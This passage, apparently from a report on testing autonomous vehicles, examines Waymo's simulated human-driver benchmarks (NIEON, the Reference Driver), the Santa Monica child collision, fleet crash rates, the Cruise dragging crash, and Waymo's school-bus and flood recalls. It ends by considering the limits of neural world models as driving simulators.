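The perfect score for initiators was almost guaranteed, because a car that obeys red lights and speed limits will not repeat a crash caused by a driver who ignored them. Avoiding these crashes is still a real benefit, since such drivers kill people. But the test covers only the mistakes that humans make, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may get into dangerous situations of their own. No human driver in Chandler died by freezing in a roundabout, so a car that froze in one,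 as Autoware did at Mcity, could still have a perfect score there.

The responder results are more informative because the car had to detect a danger and act. But the simulations used only one reconstruction of each crash, even though the records varied in quality, and they left out most of the surrounding traffic. An empty neighbouring lane makes swerving easier than it may have been in the original crash.

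### NIEON, a model of an attentive driver

Many of the original Chandler drivers were drunk, and others may have been tired or distracted, so they set a low standard. For the 2022 study, Waymo built a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time.

NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains that people react when events violate their expectations, and faster when the violation is sudden. For each type of conflict, an analyst marks when the surprising event begins and when the evidence for it is complete. A statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving estimates a single reaction time from the interval between them. NIEON then brakes, with deceleration rising to 8.3 m/s² over about 0.28 seconds, or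 brakes and swerves at the same time.

NIEON starts driving only when the conflict begins, from the speed and position the Waymo car had reached. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency response, and any earlier caution or lack of caution is the same for both.

The Waymo car and NIEON could be compared only in the 16 responder cases that needed urgent action. The Waymo car avoided 12 of these collisions and NIEON avoided 10. By the study's injury model, the car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact.

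Waymo's lead of 12 to 10 is weak evidence because the outcomes differed in only two crashes. If neither driver were better, both differences would favour Waymo one time in four. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, since the Waymo car had the lower risk in all six cases where either driver crashed, which would happen by chance once in 64. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to faster reactions, which is plausible for a computer with sensors facing every direction.

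In one of the six cases, a higher speed gave NIEON a slightly higher injury risk than the original human driver. The human had been travelling just below the speed limit, but NIEON inherited the Waymo car's speed, which was at the limit, and did not slow down in time.

Waymo described both of its 2022 papers, one on reaction times and one on the Chandler comparison, as peer-reviewed, but did not name a journal or reviewers in its announcement. The company also uses NIEON when it decides whether new software is ready for the road, so the model's assumptions affect those decisions as well as publicity.

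### The Reference Driver

Waymo's newer model of a human driver, the Reference Driver, has had more public scrutiny. Schumann, Engström and colleagues published it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Three of the seven authors work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo. The model is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

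At each time step in a conflict, the model estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly its image is growing. It cannot detect very slow growth, which delays its reaction to distant vehicles. It then generates many paths that the other vehicle might take, favouring those that obey traffic rules. The model anticipates danger by giving more weight to paths that lead to a crash if the other vehicle begins to break a rule, for instance by drifting over the centre line.

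The model next checks how well its current plan would work across these possible futures. The worse the plan looks, the more "surprise" the model adds to a running total. It keeps the plan until the total reaches a threshold, then compares a limited number of new plans and chooses one, weighing the risk and severity of a collision against lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh braking or steering.

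In one run, the simulated driver was following another car at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to brake. Moving its foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

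| Conflict | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Published analyses of reaction times and braking | Reacted later at longer following gaps and braked harder in more urgent cases, as people do |
| An oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a driving simulator in Leeds | Collided often in the same version as people did; steered at least half a second later than people in another |
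| A car turns right into the lane without giving way | 26 people for each of two versions, in a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada | Typical reaction times mostly within 0.2 seconds; slightly fewer collisions in the harder version |

The third comparison is the best evidence for the model because the team had not tuned it to those results. The team also removed the model's mechanisms one at a time, and no simpler version matched people as well in all three conflicts. For example, a version that replanned at every step, without waiting for surprise to build up, avoided every collision in the harder junction test, where many people crashed.

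The tests did not include pedestrians, and each involved only one other vehicle. The detailed human data came from driving simulators, where people know that a crash cannot hurt them. All three tests measured what drivers do after a conflict has begun. Waymo (2026) says the Reference Driver can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, but the tests did not check whether the model slows down beforehand as a careful person would.

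The model's skill also depends on its settings. In the version of the oncoming-car test that people found hardest, it collided in 82% of runs, but this fell to 52% when the team let it consider ten times as many plans. The extra planning also made it match the study's participants less closely. Waymo calls the Reference Driver a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, but the team chose its settings to reproduce what ordinary participants did, including their crashes. A company that used it as a pass mark could make the test easier or harder by changing how many plans the model considers. Waymo has released research code for the model under a non-commercial licence, so academics can at least examine the effect of such choices.

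### The collision in Santa Monica

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left with nobody on board, and drove past a queue of five stopped vehicles facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

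Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published a few days later, said that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement did not name the model, but the version quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links to the 2022 announcement of NIEON.

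The two speeds are different kinds of evidence. The car's speed comes from a real event, while the human's comes from a simulation whose details Waymo did not publish. A simple calculation shows what the simulated figure depends on. Assume that both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s². A car that slows from speed v to speed u then covers a distance of

(v² − u²) / (2 × 7).

Slowing from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph (2.7 m/s) takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph (6.3 m/s) takes 1.3 metres. The simulated human driver must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres closer to the child, a distance a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 7.6 m/s.

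On these assumptions, Waymo's claim means that its car began to brake about 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. That is believable, and the difference matters because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the result is sensitive to small errors. If the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would be about 12 mph, and if they reacted a tenth later, it would be about 16 mph. Attentive people's reaction times vary by more than that, but Waymo gave a single figure with no range.

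### Approach speed

The 14 mph figure also assumes that the attentive human would have been driving at 17 mph, because NIEON uses the car's speed. To see how much this matters, suppose that the Waymo car took 0.2 seconds to start braking after the child appeared and the human took 0.5 seconds. Under these assumptions, the child appeared 5.1 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance fixed and changes only the approach speed.

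| Approach speed | Starts braking after 0.2 seconds | Starts braking after 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |

The Waymo car, approaching at 17 mph, did not stop in time. A driver approaching at 12 mph would have narrowly avoided the child, even with slower reactions. If the Waymo car had needed no reaction time, the child would have been closer when she appeared, and the driver at 12 mph would have hit her at about 2 mph.

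The Waymo car itself would have stopped in time if it had approached at 15 mph. At any constant braking rate, stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (15² is 225, and 17² − 6² is 253). According to the NTSB, the limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking another route. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues more generally that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing when compared with how such a driver would have responded to the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*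 treats this driver as a third benchmark, stricter than the average driver or an always attentive one, because a careful driver slows down before any child runs out. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, asked Waymo to release the video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

In its statement, Waymo describes how well the car braked and presents this as evidence of the system's safety benefit, but does not discuss whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's speed to KQED. He said that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The first row of the table supports this, since an attentive person driving at the legal limit of 25 mph would have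 hit the child before touching the brake.

NIEON cannot settle the dispute because it gives both drivers the same approach speed. The comparison therefore ignores the credit the car deserves for driving 8 mph below the limit and any blame for not driving slower still. Scanlon and colleagues warned in 2022 that the comparison covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun. They listed coping with blocked views among the skills that NIEON leaves out, and here an SUV hid the child. The comparison with a human at 14 mph is reasonable evidence that the car braked fast, but poor evidence that it drove as safely as a careful person would have, particularly as it had just stopped outside the school.

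The Reference Driver might eventually provide a better answer, because it can set its own speed. When Waymo announced the model in June 2026, it did not say what the model would have done in Santa Monica.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into the crash on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day, the nearby school and the presence of young pedestrians, and how the system is meant to behave around schools, including its speed. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The NTSB is investigating separately. Its preliminary account, dated 3 March, gives no probable cause and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

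### Crash rates on the road

Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to check some of the earlier predictions against experience. Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are per million miles and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
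|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts for the same distance. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, even with so few crashes. A fleet that had three such crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of up to nearly nine over that distance, which would still be 85% below the benchmark.

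Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has stayed almost the same while its driverless mileage has grown 38-fold. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in their first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023.

The benchmark comes from police reports and covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It leaves out freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. This is the right comparison for a single fleet because most of its collisions involve one Waymo car and one other vehicle. Nationally, there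 are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

The largest adjustment in the injury figures is for crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark accordingly. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA by law, and anyone can download the underlying data and repeat the analysis.

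The counts exclude crashes in which no other vehicle or person touched the Waymo car, even if its driving contributed to them, though police data on human drivers have the same gap. They also exclude dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as illegally passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a recall query over this behaviour in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

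### How far the road record supports the simulations

The Chandler study predicted that Waymo's cars would avoid most of the serious crashes that human drivers have, and the road record is consistent with this. The simulated car avoided the collision in 84 of 91 roles (92%), close to the 95% reduction in serious crashes on the road. The closeness is partly coincidental because the figures measure different things. The simulation measured how many past human crashes would disappear, while the road rate also includes any new kinds of crash that the automated car introduces. The simulations also used fatal crashes, whereas Waymo's road figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries. In the Phoenix area, which includes Chandler, the road comparison is based on about one serious crash, against the nine or ten predicted from the benchmark.

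The types of crash in simulation and on the road partly agree. In simulation, the car could not prevent other vehicles from hitting it from behind, and on the road it improves least on the benchmark in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark predicts, and these were nearly half of all its injury crashes. The remaining simulated collisions were all at junctions, but on the road the car had only 15 injury crashes of that type, while the benchmark predicts 404. Four simulated collisions are too few to show that the simulation and road results contradict each other.

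Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while the benchmark predicted 93. Even if the car in Santa Monica approached the school too fast, the fleet injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do over the same distance.

The claim that Waymo's car is better than an attentive human driver has not been tested against road data. According to Waymo, nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that driving. The comparison with the NIEON model therefore still relies on 16 simulated conflicts, the research behind the model's reaction times, and any unpublished tests Waymo has run.

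A safe car would have a good safety record on the road whatever the simulator had predicted, so the record does not show that the simulator was accurate. A direct test would use the roughly 180 injury crashes that Waymo's cars have had. For each one, engineers could load the software version that was driving, start the simulation a few seconds before the impact, and compare the simulated collision with the recorded one. For the Santa Monica crash, they would simulate the car as well as the human driver, and check whether the simulated car also hit the child at just under 6 mph.

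## Robotaxi failures that testing before release did not prevent

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo both put software on public roads that could let a car stop and then move again when it should have stayed where it was. This fault could go unnoticed if the crash rate was good.

The public records of the two cases show which parts of each failure a test would have had to include. They do not list the tests the software passed before release, so they cannot show whether a simulator produced a false pass or whether nobody had simulated the relevant scenario.

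### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. Beyond the junction, a woman was crossing the road against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath.

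Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the crash and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent had access to the car's recordings and to Cruise's engineers, but Cruise paid for the work and redacted much of the published version. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
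| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 s | The software detects that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact triggered the milder response of moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

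To determine which side of the car had been hit, the software looked up where the object had been just before the impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore got her position wrong and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.

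Exponent concluded that the mistake about the side was the root cause of this second movement and that the map error contributed. The software had also stopped identifying the object as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because it treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a person. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Each part may have worked as specified, and if so, checking the parts against their specifications would not have revealed the problem.

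The car might also have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, because the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that point. Koopman (2024) used the same calculation in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to argue that the car could have stopped in time. He also pointed out that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

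### Why tests can miss what happens after a collision

The public text of Exponent's analysis does not mention simulation before release, and reviewing Cruise's overall safety systems was outside the analysis's scope. The public text therefore does not show whether Cruise had ever simulated a person lying under the front of the car.

This case would have been easy to leave out of simulated tests. In the driving experiments described earlier, a run fails when the car hits something or comes too close to it, so nothing the car does after an impact can change the result. A developer who uses the same rule has no reason to keep the simulation running after that point.

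Real driving also provides few examples of collisions with pedestrians. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one.

The aftermath of a collision is also hard to simulate. The simulator would have to model how a person lands, which parts of the body the lidar can detect from very close range, and how the body resists the wheels. If it freezes the scene or removes the pedestrian at impact, it cannot produce this failure, however many times it runs. In that case, the failure belongs to U, the part of the risk that clean simulated miles do not bound.

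Koopman recounts that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when explaining why tracking a pedestrian through such an impact was impractical. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Testers could have found the fault without predicting the Nissan's role in this improbable chain of events. Cruise's software distinguished four sides of the car, so there were only 12 ways to mistake one side for another. Testers could have forced each mistake in a simulator, put a person where the impact had actually occurred, and checked whether the car moved. Such tests start from the errors the software could make, so testers do not need to predict the traffic events that would cause them.

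Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that, after the crash, it had spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running "extensive simulation tests" of comparable circumstances. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise could evidently simulate something close to this event once it knew what to look for.

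If every such collision caused a serious injury, the fault would add between 0.01 and 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, or 5% to 48% of the human benchmark that Waymo uses for serious crashes. Yet ordinary driving could easily have failed to reveal it. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, and at the estimated rates the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was only 5% to 39%. The recalled software dated back to October 2021, so cars may have driven with the fault for two years.

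Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote that, with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not explain how it had established this. Even if the claim is right, success in the one known case is weak evidence about other cases, such as a cyclist who falls under a rear wheel. The updated software never built up a record in driverless service, which could have provided better evidence. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure.

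### Waymo's school-bus fault

In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past these buses while children got on and off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one failure, which did not occur in earlier versions, to a change in how the company's software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature to stop cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo released the new prediction method on 20 August 2025, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

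This case shows why a clean driving record with one software version is not automatically evidence that the next version is safe. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and the release that introduced the fault came out the following month.

Waymo did not describe the tests that the August release had passed or say whether they included simulated school buses. Even with a perfectly realistic bus, a closed-loop test could have missed the fault if the tester ended the run and recorded a pass once the car had stopped, before it set off again. To catch the fault, the run had to continue for as long as a real bus might stand there, with the car in a position that the software could classify as in the way.

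The first failure that Waymo later traced to this fault occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It did not say whether the validation used simulation, track tests or something else. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

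### Whether the fix worked

Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass them illegally. By 20 November the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six, according to Claims Journal.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 incidents had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure them that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined.

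Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in the five violations may still have had the old software. Later violations are therefore better evidence of whether the fix worked. By about mid-January the district's count had reached 24, an increase of five in roughly five school weeks. At the earlier rate there would have been seven or eight, and chance would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The count is compatible with both Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and no improvement.

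In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo had found the whole problem. The recall describes cars that yield to a bus and then set off too early, but he writes that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down. If so, there was probably at least one other fault, and the fix could have passed every test of the behaviour described in the recall while the violations continued.

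Any developer that uses simulation to validate a fix risks testing too narrowly, because engineers build the test scenarios from their own explanation of the failure, which may be incomplete. Running more variations of those scenarios does not help. A better check is to rebuild every recorded incident, including those that do not fit the explanation, and confirm that the old software fails in the simulator as it did on the road. Otherwise, a pass by the new software does not show that the fix works.

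Waymo's reply to an Austin television station, which Koopman quotes, suggests that the company was also looking at perception. Waymo said that it had met with the school district, that the two had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", and that it was reviewing the results. The fault in the recall was in prediction and planning, and could have occurred even when a car correctly recognized the flashing lights. Waymo did not say in its reply whether it wanted the data to train the software, test it or make simulated buses more realistic.

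In the same reply, Waymo said that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a fair defence of the fleet's overall safety, and Waymo also reported no collisions from the school-bus fault. But neither fact shows that the fix works, because passing a bus leads to a collision only if a child is in the way.

Koopman applies his benchmark of a careful and competent driver to each situation separately, so he does not think a good average excuses a clear failure in one. He wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its operating domain until it could prove it had solved the problem. He regards the repeated violations as a collapse of the company's safety argument, because its validation process had approved the original software and then the attempted fixes.

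Koopman also compares Waymo's cars with Austin's human drivers. He divides the 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12 for every 100 cars, and puts the human figure at about 1 in 100. This exaggerates the difference, because robotaxis spend much more time on the road than private cars. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, or around 650 miles each. If a private car covers a third of that distance, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about fourfold. Even with this rough adjustment, the comparison does not support the idea that Waymo's cars were better than people at stopping for school buses.

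### Remote assistants

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then passed it on a human's advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

The car, which had no passengers, was approaching the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises driverless cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

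A software-in-the-loop test could easily record this encounter as a pass, because the software stopped the car and sent a reasonable question to a remote assistant. If the simulator supplied the correct answer in the assistant's place, the simulated car would have waited. The review of 235 simulation studies described earlier divides a driving test into six components, none of which is a remote assistant.

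To see how much this omission can matter, let a be the probability that the software passes a stopped bus without asking for help, q the probability that it asks, and e the probability that the assistant wrongly tells it to go. The probability of an illegal pass is then

a + q · e.

Suppose a developer simulates 3,000 encounters with buses, gives the car the right answer whenever it asks for help, and sees no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate with correct answers, a, is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the real car asks for help at one bus in five and assistants wrongly tell it to go in 2% of those cases, their errors add 0.4 percentage points. The true failure rate is then at least four times the bound from the simulator. Making the software more cautious may not help much, because a car that asks more often relies more on its assistants.

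A developer could measure the error rate e without putting anyone at risk, by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work. The recordings would need the same image quality, delay and time pressure as live calls. Testers could then use the measured rate in the simulator.

Remote staff were also involved in the Cruise crash, but the car did not wait for them. According to Koopman, they connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. He recommends that a car stay still after a collision until a remote assistant has assessed the situation. The Austin case shows that this safeguard also needs testing, because it depends on the assistant being right.

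### The federal recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. It did not publish the total number of incidents (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*).

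The fix may still have lowered the weekly rate of violations, even though most of the incidents came later. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before 17 November, and NHTSA had much longer afterwards to find incidents. But the update did not end the violations, so whatever validation Waymo carried out was not enough to show that its cars would reliably stop for school buses.

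Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The NTSB is investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between that date and the opening of the query. If Waymo's cars committed no violations in Austin in those weeks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 violations a week with 95% confidence, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate.

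That would be good evidence that either Waymo's later changes had worked or the company had kept its cars away from buses. It would not be conclusive, because not every violation leads to a citation and some buses may have no cameras. It would also come from driving near real children, which simulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo responded by restricting where and when its cars could drive. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the problem did not come from a recent update.

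Waymo did not mention simulation when it described the fault, so the recall is not evidence that its cars had handled floods in simulation before failing in a real one.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. To restrict driving in this way, the company has to predict where floods are likely, but it does not need a simulator that can show how the car will behave in deep water. It can compare its flood predictions with weather records without sending a car into the water.

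Koopman wanted Waymo to do something similar about school buses. He points out that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016 and that school districts publish the locations and approximate times of their stops. Waymo could have used this information to avoid most buses that were loading students while it worked on the software.

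## Test worlds generated by neural networks

In February 2026, about two months before one of its cars failed to stop for a flooded road, Waymo published a simulated drive through a suburban street under water, with furniture floating in it. A neural network had generated the scene, rather than an engineer building it by hand. Researchers call such a network a world model. It generates what a vehicle would sense next, given the vehicle's actions, so it can serve as a simulator.

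World models can produce dangerous scenes that are too rare to record and too laborious to build, so they could fill many gaps in simulated testing. But a generated flood that looks real does not show how a car would behave in an actual flood. Waymo did not say how its software had driven in the generated street.

### The Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind trained Genie 3, a general-purpose world model, on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate what the cameras and lidar on Waymo's cars would detect. The resulting simulator gets its scenes from a different source than the two older kinds of driving simulator do.

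| Kind of simulator | Source of the scene | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Engineers model the road, the objects and the physics | Leaves out whatever nobody modelled |
| Reconstruction | Software fits a 3D scene to a recorded drive | Breaks down where the recording cameras could not see |
| World model | A network generates sensor data from patterns in its training data | Can generate something plausible but wrong |

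One common reconstruction method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of small translucent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. This works well near the original route. If the simulated car turns down a side street that the real car only drove past, the method has few images of that street to fit, and the rendered view degrades badly. Waymo says its world model stays realistic there because it can generate what the recording lacks.

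Write oₜ for the sensor data at step t and aₜ for the car's action. In its simplest form, a world model draws the next sensor data from a learned probability distribution,

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(o | oₜ, aₜ),

and the driving software uses them to choose its next action. In a hand-built simulator, an engineer can check the lidar formula or the braking formula against measurements. In a world model, the glare on the windscreen and the pedestrian's next step both come out of p, which has no separate formula for either. Each generated step is also the starting point for the next, so errors can build up. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and uses a more efficient version of the model for them.

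Engineers can control the Waymo model in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead at a junction where it gave way. They can change the layout by placing other road users or altering the traffic lights. They can also use a written description to add conditions such as fog or nightfall, or to create an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

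Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" and supports this with demonstration videos. It gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how accurately the scene responds to the car's actions, or how often a simulated run ends the same way as a real one. Its claim that simulating such events creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark" depends on those figures.

Google has since announced a successor, Genie 4, but only selected testers can use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). In a driving test, a car could pass only because a pedestrian walked behind a van and the model failed to generate them again on the other side. Waymo's specially trained model may drift less, but the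 company has not published a measurement.

### Events with no real run to compare

If no Waymo car has ever encountered an elephant, nobody can measure the reality gap in a simulated encounter, because there is no real run to compare it with.

Suppose a simulated taxi meets an elephant at 30 miles an hour and stops 5 metres short. This is evidence of safety only if the elephant looks right to the cameras, returns the right pattern of lidar points and moves as a real one would near a car. The camera images may be accurate, because Genie 3's training videos probably included plenty of elephants. But ordinary video contains no lidar data, so the network has to infer an elephant's lidar pattern from those of other objects that Waymo's cars have scanned. Its errors may therefore be largest in rare scenes, which are the ones developers most need to simulate.

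Adding elephants to the simulator moves a possible failure from U, the failures the simulator cannot produce, to S, the failures it can, only if a generated elephant causes the same mistake as a real one. Suppose the software would mistake a real elephant's legs for tree trunks, but the generated lidar shows one solid body. The simulated car then always stops, and the failure remains in U even though the test library contains many elephants.

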